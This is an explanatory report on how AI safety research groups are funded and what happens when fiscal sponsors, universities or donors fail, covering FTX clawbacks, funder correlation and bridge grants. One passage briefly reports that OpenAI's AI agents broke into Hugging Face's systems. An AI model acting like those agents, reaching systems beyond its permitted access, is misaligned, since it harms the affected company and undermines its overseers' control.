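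Wytham Abbey shows how one project can cost a charity's other projects money even without a lawsuit. The charity bought it in 2022 with £17 million of support from Open Philanthropy, which later stopped backing the project. The house then took more than a year to sell and went for only £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). Meanwhile, the charity moved more than £250,000 from its central fund to pay the running costs, according to Effective Ventures Foundation UK's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025). Part of that fund's income comes from charges on the other projects.

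### When the sponsor fails

Effective Ventures stayed solvent throughout, but the International Humanities Center, a California sponsor with more than two hundred projects, did not. In December 2011 its director told some of the projects that it was running a large deficit, and a month later told them it would close. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Vanishing Act* (2012) reported that about $1 million was missing. Losses listed for 45 of the projects totaled more than $890,000, including $404,967 lost by the Afghan Women's Mission. Several groups lost everything they had. The FBI and California's attorney general looked into the case, but by May 2012 the projects had reported no repayments.

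A sponsor can get into this position without anyone stealing. Its projects' money often sits in the same bank accounts as its own, so in a bad year it can pay its rent and staff from their balances and hope to refill them later. *Fiscal Sponsorship* (Takagi, 2025), a lawyer's presentation on how sponsors fail, lists this danger first. It also lists taking on too many public grants, because government agencies often reimburse a project's costs months after they are incurred and the sponsor has to cover them in the meantime.

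The Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia lost more than $400,000, and the projects it sponsored began reporting unpaid invoices and payroll problems. It ended its sponsorship program on 31 December 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’* reports that the federation's chief executive promised to raise relief money but couldn't say when it would arrive. Some projects had already laid off staff. In Oakland, an arts project has accused its sponsor, the Marcus Foster Education Institute, of misusing the project's budget and leaving the project's staff without pay or health insurance, according to KQED.

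Open Collective Foundation's closure was much more orderly. In February 2024 it told the more than 600 projects it hosted that it would dissolve by the end of the year.

| Deadline in 2024 | What the projects had to stop doing |
|---|---|
| 15 March | Accepting donations |
| 30 June | Employing staff |
| 30 September | Spending or transferring money |

The projects could take their balances with them, and many moved to new sponsors or set up their own charities. Open Collective Foundation (2024) acknowledged that many others had to stop operating. A research team in this position would have had about four months to find its staff a new employer, and only a few weeks before it had to turn away donations.

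Long-established sponsors can also fail. Fusion Partnerships in Baltimore had been a sponsor for more than two decades when it closed its sponsorship services in 2025, following tax liens and a critical audit, according to CharityWatch's *Nonprofit Fiscal Sponsor Ends Services to Grassroots Charities* (2025).

If a sponsor goes bankrupt, a Model C project can file a claim for any money the sponsor had agreed to pay it. A Model A project can't, because it is part of the bankrupt organisation. It has to rely on donors' restrictions on their gifts, and on a state attorney general willing to enforce them.

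### Universities and the Future of Humanity Institute

A university that hosts an institute acts much like a Model A sponsor, since it employs the researchers and owns the grants. It is much less likely than a small sponsor to run out of money, and the greater risk is that it will stop wanting the institute.

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it became one of the first academic centres to study risks from advanced AI. It had willing donors, including Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of up to about £13 million over three years in 2018. But the institute belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

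Most of the public detail comes from the institute's side, and Oxford gave no detailed explanation. Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's researchers, wrote in its final report that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also thought the institute had put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty.

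A binding pledge or a large endowment would not have saved the institute, because it could not use the money to hire. Funds held outside the university would have been more useful. The British Effective Ventures charity held about £249,000 for the institute in mid-2023, enough to pay only a few researchers for a year.

GovAI began inside the institute and left Oxford in 2021, when Effective Ventures became its sponsor. It was still adding researchers when it became independent in November 2024, seven months after the institute closed. GovAI probably found the move much easier because it left early, while it still had staff and willing funders.

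### Terms that reduce the risk

The most valuable term in a sponsorship agreement is the right to leave. The agreement should require the sponsor to transfer the project's money, equipment and data to another charity of the project's choice within a fixed time, such as 60 days. The transfer should also cover code and publications, because the two models differ in who owns intellectual property, according to a City of Chicago guide. The sponsor should also have to give at least six months' notice before ending the arrangement. If the host is a university, the funder can write into the grant that unspent money follows the lead researcher to a new host. The university has to agree to this, so it should be settled before the university accepts the grant.

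The donor should restrict the gift to the project in writing, since a sponsor can undo its own earmarks. The agreement should forbid the sponsor from borrowing from the project's balance. A separate bank account makes the money harder to spend by mistake and easier to trace later. But in Model A the sponsor still owns the account, and a court might let the sponsor's creditors reach it.

A project should get a monthly statement of its own balance and read the sponsor's yearly accounts. The most useful check is whether the sponsor has enough cash and other liquid assets to cover all the restricted funds it holds. At the start of 2009, the International Humanities Center had $1.29 million in cash and savings against about $1.56 million in restricted funds, or 83%. By the end of that year, it had $456,000 against $1.55 million, or 29%. It collapsed two years later. Anyone who read its tax filing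 could have seen the problem, but most projects had hired a sponsor so they wouldn't have to deal with accounts.

A sponsor's liquid assets can fall short of its restricted funds even if it hasn't misused any money. In June 2024, Effective Ventures' British charity had £1.3 million less in liquid assets, after subtracting debts, than in restricted funds, because so much of its money was tied up in property. A year later it had a surplus of £62,563, less than one day's spending. A sponsor with so little money of its own can't absorb even a small clawback without help from donors.

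### Sponsorship or independence

Sponsorship is usually cheaper for a small project. Suppose an independent group spends $80,000 a year plus 3% of its budget on accounting, audits, insurance and similar costs, and a sponsor would charge 10%.

| Yearly budget | Sponsor's fee | Own administration |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $89,000 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| $2 million | $200,000 | $140,000 |
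| $5 million | $500,000 | $230,000 |

On these numbers, independence becomes cheaper than sponsorship at a budget of about $1.1 million. A large project can often negotiate a lower fee, which raises the break-even point.

The risk that a sponsor fails adds little to the average cost of sponsorship. If a project keeps its $2 million annual budget with a sponsor that has a 1% chance of failing each year, and would lose half the money in a failure, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. But a failure would cost the project $1 million and leave its staff without an employer. Independence removes this risk and the risk from other projects' mistakes, but not the group's own risks, and a new organisation with one part-time bookkeeper may make more mistakes than a good sponsor would.

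A funder that wants to pay a long grant in advance would be safer putting the later years' money in an escrow or trust than giving it all to the sponsor at once. The escrow or trust would pay the sponsor every few months and could pay a different host if the project moves.

A sponsored team can also set up its own charity, get tax-exempt status for it and leave it dormant. This might cost a few thousand dollars at first and somewhat less each year after. If the sponsor fails or asks the team to leave, the team already has somewhere to send its money, and it can move its staff there once it has arranged payroll and insurance.

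## Several funders and earned revenue

A program that gets a quarter of its money from each of four funders can lose one and keep 75% of its income. That is the usual argument for having several funders, and it holds as long as the others don't leave at the same time. AI safety funders might leave together, because much of the field's money depends on the share prices of a few companies.

### How much an extra funder helps

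A funder's volatility is how far its yearly giving typically strays from its average. The correlation between two funders is 0 if their giving varies independently and 1 if it always rises and falls together. Suppose a group gets equal amounts from n funders, each with volatility s, and the correlation between any two of them is r. The variance of the group's income, which is the square of its volatility, is then

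(s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r)

Each funder supplies 1/n of the income and so adds s²/n² to the variance, for a total of s²/n across the n funders. The term in r is there because each funder's giving moves with that of the other n − 1.

With four independent funders, the variance is s²/4, so volatility halves. If r is 0.6, the variance is 0.7s² and volatility falls by only about 16%. The table shows the group's volatility as a share of what it would be with one funder.

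| Funders | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 81% | 89% | 97% |
| 4 | 50% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| 10 | 32% | 61% | 80% | 95% |
| No limit | 0% | 55% | 77% | 95% |

Volatility understates the problem because a research group can usually survive a bad year but not the loss of its whole income. Suppose a group has four funders, each with a 10% chance of leaving in any year. In the correlated case, there is a 6.25% chance each year of a market crash that makes all four leave, and in a year without a crash each has a 4% chance of leaving independently. Each funder's total chance of leaving is still 10%, and the correlation between any two funders' departures is exactly 0.6.

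| Chance each year of losing | One funder | Four independent funders | Four funders, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one funder | 10% | 34% | 20% |
| At least half the income | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| All the income | 10% | 0.01% | 6% |

The average loss is 10% of income in every column. Having several independent funders replaces a rare disaster with small losses every few years, which a reserve can cover. If the funders tend to fail or withdraw together, more than half of the risk of disaster remains.

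### Measuring concentration

Few groups get equal amounts from each funder. The unevenness is usually measured with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists first used for markets. Hung (2019), in *Knowledge Advancement in Nonprofit and Public Management Research*, defines it for nonprofits as the sum of the squares of each source's share of income. If a group gets 70% of its money from one funder, 20% from another and 10% from a third, the index is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.54. It would be 1 with a single funder and 0.25 with four equal ones. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal funders, here about 1.9, so this group's funding is slightly more concentrated than if it had two equal funders.

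The index, H, also extends the formula to funders of unequal size. If they all have the same volatility, s, and every pair has the same correlation, r, the variance is s²(H + (1 − H)r).

On its own, though, the index leaves out r. A group with four equal funders scores 0.25 whether the funders' money comes from four different industries or from one company's shares. Qu (2016), in *Two Essays on Nonprofit Finance*, criticises earlier research for relying on the index and instead uses tax returns to estimate the risk of five types of nonprofit income and how closely they move together.

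### Research on nonprofit revenue

The best-known evidence for diversification comes from Carroll and Stater (2009), who studied almost 300,000 American nonprofits from 1991 to 2003 in *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations*. Revenue was less volatile at larger nonprofits and at those that relied more equally on earned income, investments and contributions. It was more volatile at nonprofits that relied mainly on contributions.

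A nonprofit can benefit from diversifying its funding without splitting it evenly. William Foster, of the consultancy Bridgespan, said in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket* that in their study the first 5% or 10% of diversification mattered most. The formula shows the same pattern for two independent sources. Moving from 100% reliance on one to a 90/10 split cuts volatility by 9 percentage points, while moving from 60/40 to 50/50 cuts it by only 1.4.

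Newer work suggests that the benefit can disappear in a recession. Choi's *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility* followed 10,636 American nonprofits from 2004 to 2012. Those with more diversified revenue had steadier income before the 2008 recession, but the difference vanished during the recession and hadn't returned by 2012. Choi attributes this to sources of revenue becoming more correlated in a crisis. Government grants and fees for services helped steady revenue, while investment income made it more volatile. The study left out nonprofits with fewer than seven years of data, which excludes many that closed, so it can't show whether diversification helped nonprofits survive.

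*Nonprofit Revenue Strategy and Downside Risk* (2023), using data from 2008 to 2012, found that diversification could reduce both volatility and extreme losses. It looked at whether nonprofits combined revenue sources that tend to move in opposite directions, while Choi measured how evenly they spread their revenue. These seemingly contradictory results both make sense if the correlation between sources matters more than evenness.

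Studies disagree on whether diversifying revenue improves nonprofits' financial health. Hung and Mark Hager reviewed the literature for a meta-analysis published in 2019. Their summary in Nonprofit Quarterly, *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, says that diversification sometimes helps, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes does harm. Hung says about half the studies favour diversification and half favour concentration. One reason is that researchers define financial health differently, with measures that include growth, volatility, profit and survival. The type of nonprofit also matters. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* studied 11,335 emergency nonprofits from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification harmed them.

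The strongest evidence for relying on one type of funder concerns growth. More than 200,000 nonprofits opened in the United States after 1970, but *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Fine, 2007) found only 144 that had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Most of these had raised the bulk of their money from one type of funder, such as government or corporations. Foster and Fine's Bridgespan colleagues later repeated the analysis in *Stanford Social Innovation Review* for nonprofits founded since 1990. Of the 297 that had passed $50 million, 269 got at least 60% of their revenue from one type of source, and the average share was 90%. About 30% of the 269 also had a second type that supplied at least a tenth. Large gifts from foundations and individuals were the main source for 33 of them, compared with 2 in the earlier study.

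Both Bridgespan studies covered only successful nonprofits. Thousands of others with equally concentrated funding may have closed when they lost their one source, and neither study would have counted them.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because growth and stability are different goals. A nonprofit grows by getting very good at raising one kind of money, and a second kind makes its income steadier. Most of this research also compares types of income rather than individual funders. A group with twenty foundations would count as fully concentrated, just like a group with one, so the studies don't help much with the most common choice in AI safety, whether to look for a second foundation. The formula is a better guide to that choice, and its result depends mainly on r.

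### Anthropic's shares and safety funding

Nobody has published an estimate of r for AI safety funders, but it is probably high. Moskovitz and Tuna, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. According to KQED, a spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. They can't take the money back, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, the amount available for grants rises and falls with Anthropic's value.

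Much of the new money that safety groups hope for comes from one company, Anthropic. Its founders have pledged 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of the company's November listing. Many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic matches employees' share donations with more of its own stock.

Olson reports that the planned public benefit fund, which would hold 5% of Anthropic's shares, will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. If Anthropic became insolvent, its ownership of the fund would pass to its bankruptcy estate, and the shares inside the fund would be worth little. Only money the fund had already given away would be out of creditors' reach, unless it was clawed back.

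Funders faced a mild test in the autumn of 2026. Ten days before Anthropic's listing, Scherer (2026) wrote in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street* that stocks and bonds linked to AI had fallen hardest in several bad weeks for the markets. KQED reported that the chip maker Nvidia had recently been in turmoil too. Anthropic still listed at a record price, so the values of AI companies don't always move together, but a general loss of confidence in AI would probably lower them all.

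Suppose a safety group gets 50% of its income from Coefficient, 20% from Tallinn's fund, 15% from employees of AI companies, 10% from a government and 5% from selling services. Its index is 0.325, equivalent to about three equal funders. But if Coefficient, Tallinn and the employees would all cut back in the same crash, it makes more sense to count them as one source providing 85% of income. The index then rises to 0.735, equivalent to about 1.4 equal funders. If a crash led all three to cut their giving by 60%, the group would lose 51% of its income.

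Funders in a small field are also linked by reputation and friendship, so a scandal that makes one nervous about a group could easily make the others nervous too. Lightcone Infrastructure says that about half of the people who recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund have had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone because of friendships with its staff. Lightcone also lost both FTX and Open Philanthropy as funders, for reasons unrelated to AI shares.

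### Whether outside scrutiny depends on valuations

Redwood Research was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood's main support is a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan (2026) concludes in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but Stan notes that this projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

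The argument is convincing about when funding would fall short. If AI companies lost most of their value, they would be under pressure to cut their own safety work and release products sooner, just when outside groups had less money to check on them.

The argument is less convincing about the total amount. An 80% fall in Anthropic's shares would cut the value of the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion, which is still more than twenty times what Coefficient expects to commit this year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Even a small part of that could keep every existing group going if the founders paid it and chose to spend it on safety, but neither is certain. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press, in the story KQED republished, that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Groups working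 on global poverty and animal welfare also hope for the money, and the US Treasury secretary has said that at least one founder will donate to a children's savings program.

Funders who hold AI shares might also steer researchers away from findings that could lower the share price. A 1% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost the planned fund $750 million, about twenty times Redwood's grant. Moving the Moskovitz and Tuna stake to a nonprofit removes the couple's personal gain, but the nonprofit would still have less to give if the shares fell. There is no public evidence that Coefficient has influenced a grantee's findings in this way. Paying a grant in advance, with no right to review results, would also give the funder little opportunity to do so. Berger said at a public discussion in July 2026 that he didn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in future giving. Having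 more funders would help, but less so if most of them hold the same shares.

### Governments and small donors

Where a new funder's money comes from can matter more than how many funders a group has. If a group has four equal funders whose contributions have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, its total funding is 16% less volatile than with a single funder. Replacing one of the four with an independent funder of the same size would make it 31% less volatile than with a single funder, while adding six more funders like the original four would make it only 20% less volatile.

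Government money is the most obvious candidate. Tax receipts fall when markets crash, but governments can borrow, and in Choi's study government grants helped to steady revenue. The main risk is political, as when Britain cut aid in 2021 and NIH terminated grants. Government funding can also be narrow. Lightcone says that grant programs such as the one run by ARIA, a British government research agency, fund research directly but not the infrastructure that supports it. A government program may also not be fully independent of AI companies. OpenAI, for example, provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money.

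A group with many small donors can predict roughly how many will stop giving. Suppose it has 1,000 donors who each give $1,000 a year, and each has a 30% chance of stopping, independently of the others. The group will almost certainly lose between 27% and 33% of them, so it can plan to replace about 300. If one donor gives the full $1 million instead, with the same 30% chance of stopping, the group will either keep all of that money or lose all of it, and can't plan around a predictable yearly loss.

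In AI safety, however, small donors aren't independent either. Lightcone depends mainly on individuals, and it says many LessWrong readers got rich by buying cryptocurrency and Nvidia shares early. If those readers are also its donors, a crash in AI shares would reduce its donations along with everyone else's. Raising the money also takes a lot of work. Lightcone's appeal for 2026 runs to almost 15,000 words, and MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised little more than half of its target.

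The case is stronger for donors whose wealth comes from unrelated industries, such as property, retail or medicine. They may know little about AI safety, so a group could spend a year explaining its work before getting a first grant. But that grant would reduce the group's risk more than another of the same size from someone who works at an AI company.

### Contracts with AI companies

AI companies can pay a research group to test their models, investigate accidents or build safety tools. These contracts often include access to unreleased models and internal records, which no foundation can offer. They also carry less risk of clawback than grants, because the company receives work worth what it paid. If the company goes bankrupt, though, its bankruptcy estate could still try to reclaim a payment on an old invoice as a preference.

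Earned revenue makes a group less independent of its customers. A group that gets half its income from one company will find it hard to publish a report that the company hates, even if nobody at the company asks for changes. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that created risky bonds also paid for the bonds' ratings. Other people may also discount a group's favourable findings about a company that pays it, even if the work is sound.

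The group can reduce the problem by insisting on a fixed fee paid before it reports, public disclosure of that fee, and the right to publish after a short check for security risks. It can also limit how much of its budget comes from any one company. With a $5 million budget and a 10% limit, losing an angry client costs the group at most $500,000. Philanthropic support makes these terms easier to insist on, because a group with a grant as large as Redwood's can afford to turn down a company that refuses them.

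Testing contracts do little to spread risk, because the money comes from the same companies whose shares support the field's donors, and outside testing is easy to cut in a bad year. Donations from individual employees have the same weakness but threaten independence less, since no single employee can cut off the funding.

### Lightcone's venue

A nonprofit can also sell services to the public or to other nonprofits. Lightcone owns Lighthaven, a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley, and rents it out for events. According to its 2025 accounts, Lightcone earned a lot but still depended on donations.

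| Lightcone in 2025 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue from the venue | 3.2 |
| Cost of the venue, including 1.0 of mortgage interest | −3.6 |
| LessWrong and other projects | −1.7 |
| Interest for 2024, paid a year late | −1.0 |
| Gap that donations had to fill | 3.1 |

Lightcone's venue brought in $3.2 million, which didn't cover the venue's own costs. If all donations had stopped, that revenue would not have paid for a single month of LessWrong or the other projects. The concentration index doesn't account for costs, so Lightcone still scores as well diversified. It got about half its money from customers and half from donors, which gives a score of 0.50, the lowest possible with two sources. A group measuring how well earned revenue protects its research should therefore count only the profit.

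The mortgage is the main reason the venue needs donations. Before interest, the venue made a surplus of about $600,000, enough to pay for a third of Lightcone's other projects. A donor who paid off the loan would in effect give Lightcone a small endowment, though its income would depend on bookings. If bookings fell by a quarter and costs stayed the same, revenue would drop by $800,000 and the venue would need $1.2 million in donations instead of $400,000. Outside organisations run almost all of the events, and many of them work on AI and presumably rely on the same funders as Lightcone. If one of those funders withdrew, these organisations would have less to spend on conferences just as Lightcone lost funding too.

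Lightcone's smaller ventures show how little most services bring in. LessOnline, its yearly conference for bloggers, drew more than 600 people in 2025 and made a profit of between $50,000 and $100,000, after breaking even the year before. That profit would pay for at most three weeks of Lightcone's other projects. Inkhaven, a month-long residency that 41 writers paid to attend, almost covered its costs. Both events may still be well worth running for other reasons.

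Earned revenue can also affect donations. Hung cites some studies in which it drove donors away and others in which it attracted them. Hung and Hager describe a museum visitor who buys a book in the gift shop, which makes the museum $15, and then feels no need to give the $150 he might otherwise have given. A research group could lose far more if a large funder saw the group's consulting income and cut its grant by the same amount.

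Starting a business also takes skills that researchers may not have. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Truth or Consequences* found that some diversity of funding helps but too much raises costs and complicates operations. For most safety groups, the most practical services to sell are probably ones that use what they already know, such as training courses or evaluation software.

### How many funders are worth the time

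Every funder wants applications, calls and reports, and much of that work falls on senior researchers because funders want to talk to the people doing the research. Suppose a group has ten researchers and spends $5 million a year, so each week of a researcher's time costs about $10,000. Each funder takes four weeks a year. If the group loses half its income or more, it has to stop, which costs it the equivalent of a year's work, or $5 million. As before, each funder has a 10% chance of leaving each year. (All these figures are invented.)

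| Equal funders | Researchers' time | Expected loss if funders are independent | Expected loss if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $80,000 | $950,000 | $680,000 |
| 4 | $160,000 | $260,000 | $360,000 |
| 10 | $400,000 | $8,000 | $310,000 |

Two equal funders are worse than one for this group, because it can't survive on half its income and either funder could withdraw. A second funder helps only if the group has a reserve or could cut its spending quickly. After counting the researchers' time, four funders are clearly better than one if they are independent, but only slightly better if they are correlated. Going from four to ten roughly breaks even if the funders are independent, but if they are correlated, it costs $240,000 of research time to avoid about $40,000 of expected loss.

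Ten funders at four weeks each would take 40 weeks a year, which is most of one person's job. In a small group, this work often falls to the person with the best research ideas. Hiring a fundraiser for $150,000 might save half of those weeks.

Funders can reduce the cost of having several funders more easily than grantees can. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a system, built with Lightcone's help, that lets many evaluators and several funders consider applications together. If other funders accepted the same application and yearly report, a group could add a funder with perhaps one week of work instead of four. Ten independent funders would then cost the group $100,000 a year in research time, less than four funders cost it now.

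## Bridge money from other funders

A program that has lost its main funder and saved little can still survive if somebody else pays its costs for a few months. Bridge money does this with a short-term grant, loan or advance, and most of its value lies in keeping the staff together. Suppose a team costs $150,000 a month, so a six-month bridge costs $900,000. With the bridge, the team has a 60% chance of finding a lasting funder, and without it 20%. If an intact team is worth $5 million more than one that somebody has to rebuild, the bridge is worth $2 million, before counting six months of research. (These figures are invented.)

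### Finding and choosing the stranded programs

After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited applications from people whose money had never arrived, people who wanted to set FTX money aside for creditors, and anyone else the collapse had hurt, such as someone expecting money from another grantee (*Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, 2022). The form was short, and one applicant reported that people were told to attach their old Future Fund application instead of writing anything new.

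Deciding which grantees to save was harder. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's first statement about FTX suggested asking the Future Fund's former team which grants they were most enthusiastic about, and starting with those. The fund had already vetted applicants heavily, and its open call had accepted only 69 of more than 1,700 applications. The commenter's case was that the people and their ideas were as good as before, and that each dollar should achieve more now that less money was available. Another commenter replied that some projects had been worth funding only while money was plentiful, and that supporting them for years would take money from better ones.

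Open Philanthropy mostly took the second view. It judged FTX's grantees by the same standard as its other applicants, though it promised to consider the benefits of continuity. It was also raising that standard. In November it paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" programs, which aim to improve the long-run future and included AI safety. It then ranked nearly all the grants those programs had made in the previous eighteen months, along with some of FTX's, by asking which of any two it would make if it could make only one. It sometimes ranked the first $1 million of a grant well above the next $1 million. Splitting grants this way is useful in a rescue because a funder can pay for a team's core without paying for its expansion.

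Open Philanthropy had its new standard for grants ready by late December, about seven weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023) reports that about 40% of Open Philanthropy's past grants, by value, would clearly still qualify, and another 30% would under some conditions. Its best single estimate was that 55% would qualify. If the same share of the Future Fund's $90 million in unpaid promises had qualified, covering them would have cost about $50 million. That is twice the roughly $25 million that Open Philanthropy gave to technical AI safety in 2022, though many of the unpaid promises were for other subjects.

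For projects below the bar, the second commenter suggested exit grants of about three months. In the example, that would cost $450,000 and give staff enough time to finish a paper and hand over the code while they look for jobs. Open Philanthropy did something similar for individuals, recommending a total of $753,162 to help Future Fund grantees change careers.

### Paying in time

Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, made the fastest offer, two days after the bankruptcy filing. *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Nonlinear, 2022) offered bridge grants of under $10,000 through an application form that took less than ten minutes to complete. Nonlinear's staff and a few other donors provided the money. Nonlinear later closed applications and referred people to the bigger funders. A grant of that size can cover one person's rent for several months, but it would cover only two days of costs for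 the team that needs $150,000 a month.

Open Philanthropy aimed to answer requests within six weeks, and urgent ones sooner, but warned that borderline cases might take longer. Six weeks would have been soon enough for Kettnaker, whose Cambridge college gave him until 31 January, if his work had fitted Open Philanthropy's programs and met its standard for funding.

Staff time was probably a tighter limit than money. Ajeya Cotra, who had only begun making grants that autumn, later wrote in a recruitment post for Open Philanthropy that she was soon working full-time on "bailout grants", and did so until about late January. Ordinary applications for technical research presumably had to wait.

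It is unclear how much of the loss these grants replaced. Berger's annual review, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, lists the program but does not give the number of applications or a total. The career grants come to less than 1% of the unpaid promises. Grants to organisations, which Open Philanthropy recorded separately, were presumably much larger.

Open Philanthropy also let large donors add money to its effort or receive applications it forwarded. Forwarding probably added more to the total that grantees received. If a donor pays for a grant that Open Philanthropy would have made anyway, the grantee gets the same amount and Open Philanthropy has more left for something else.

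### Grants, loans and advances

A bridge doesn't have to be a gift, and the choice determines who loses if no lasting funder appears.

| Form | If lasting funding arrives | If it doesn't | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Team keeps the money | Funder bears the cost | Teams with uncertain prospects |
| Loan | Team repays | Team closes owing money | Teams waiting for a late but reliable payment |
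| Advance | Funder reduces its later grants | Funder bears the cost | Teams the funder expects to support again |
| Clawback guarantee | Funder pays only if an estate recovers the old grant | The same | Teams afraid to spend money they already have |

Loans stretch a rescue budget further than grants. If 60% of borrowers repay in full and the rest repay nothing, a $900,000 loan costs the lender $360,000 on average, so over time the same money pays for two and a half times as many bridges. But repayment takes six months' spending out of the team's next grant. Directors also shouldn't borrow unless they have good reason to think they can repay, which rules out many of the teams that most need help.

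The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives groups advances on grants from its full funding rounds. About forty people, whom it calls Speculators, can each recommend quick grants of Tallinn's money from a budget that is typically $400,000. SFF deducts the quick grant from whatever its next full round awards the same group. For example, a group that gets $50,000 early and is awarded $200,000 in the round receives another $150,000. If the round awards only $30,000, the group keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

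Soon after FTX collapsed, Tallinn doubled the budgets for these quick grants. This mostly brought forward money from the next round and didn't increase the total. It helped groups that would have run out of cash before the round ended, but it did little to replace the funding lost from FTX.

### Lightcone's advance

Tallinn used a larger advance to help Lightcone settle the FTX estate's lawsuit. He and Survival and Flourishing Corp., a company that makes grants with his money, provided $1.7 million. In return, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, he expects to pay only half of what his grant process recommends for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million.

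That will take $2.58 million of recommendations. If the process recommended a hypothetical $1 million a year, Lightcone would get half its usual support for a little over two and a half years. The other $410,000 is in effect a gift. If the process never recommended Lightcone again, there would be nothing to deduct the $1.29 million from, so it isn't an ordinary debt.

The advance probably saved Lightcone from a judgment it couldn't pay, but it moved part of the loss into later budgets. Lightcone estimated that, compared with 2022, it had lost two-thirds of its funding sources and would spend another sixth on work it had already done, which left one-sixth. Individual donors filled some of the gap in 2023. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $1 million each.

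### Why funders wouldn't guarantee against clawback

Some grantees had plenty of FTX money in the bank but were afraid to spend it. *Insurance against FTX clawbacks* (2022), a forum post by someone reviewing requests for Nonlinear, proposed that other people insure them. For example, Amy has $20,000 from FTX and pays Bill $5,000 for insurance. She can then spend the other $15,000, because Bill will pay the $20,000 if the estate demands it. Bill makes money on average if the chance of a successful clawback is below 25%.

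A single court ruling could decide many of Bill's cases at once. Suppose he insures 100 people like Amy and the chance of clawback is 10%. He collects $500,000 in premiums. If the cases are independent, he can expect to pay about $200,000. If they all depend on the same ruling, he has a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of owing $2 million. In that second case, he can't pay Amy and the others in full unless he has another $1.5 million.

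A foundation could afford that risk, but when someone asked Open Philanthropy about guaranteeing grantees against clawback, a staff member replied that it didn't expect to do so "for various reasons", though worried grantees could still apply for ordinary grants. One likely reason, suggested by a commenter, is that insurance makes it worth suing a penniless graduate student whom nobody would otherwise sue, and gives the other side less reason to settle cheaply. A guarantee covering a hundred grants of $50,000 would put $5 million behind claims that were each too small to justify a lawsuit.

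The money would also go to FTX's creditors rather than to research. For a safety funder, paying a settlement makes sense only if the grantee would otherwise close and is worth more than the alternatives. Open Philanthropy refused to pay for Lightcone's settlement, and SFF didn't say whether its 2023 grant was meant for that, according to Habryka.

One reader of the insurance proposal also objected that Amy should return unspent stolen money, not insure it. A defender answered that victims would be more likely to get paid if Bill backed the claim. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's call suggested a compromise for grantees who felt they should repay even if the law didn't require it. The funder would match whatever they returned of their own money, so that nobody could be generous entirely at the funder's expense.

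In hindsight, a guarantee for small grantees might have been cheap, since the estate told a court that suing many of them would be uneconomical. But a public guarantee could have made those suits worth bringing. An ordinary bridge grant is less likely to attract a claim if the funder pays it monthly, because the grantee never has much in the bank for an estate to collect. The funder and grantee can agree in advance that if the old grant turns out to be safe to spend, the funder will deduct the bridge from the next grant.

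### Rescues outside AI safety

When the JEHT Foundation closed after Madoff's fraud, no single funder replaced it. The activist network MoveOn asked its members to give to four legal and human-rights groups hurt by the fraud, and two large foundations, the Open Society Institute and Atlantic Philanthropies, offered to match their gifts. Several Jewish foundations pooled money for bridge loans to Jewish nonprofits. It is unclear how much of their lost JEHT funding the grantees recovered. The funders that stepped in were choosing among grantees during a financial crisis that had shrunk their own endowments.

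The US aid cuts of 2025 were far larger. The government froze most foreign aid in January and by March had cancelled about 5,200 programs run by its aid agency, USAID. Within weeks of the freeze, the donor advisers Founders Pledge and The Life You Can Save opened a joint emergency fund. Former USAID staff started Project Resource Optimization, which checked cancelled projects and gave donors a list of urgent ones with their costs. It helped raise about $110 million for roughly 80 projects, or about 1.5% of the number cancelled.

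That effort resembles the suggestion that Open Philanthropy consult the Future Fund's team. A failed funder's staff often know which grants were best and the minimum each one needs to continue, and they now have time to help. But if fraud caused the collapse, lawyers may tell them to say nothing.

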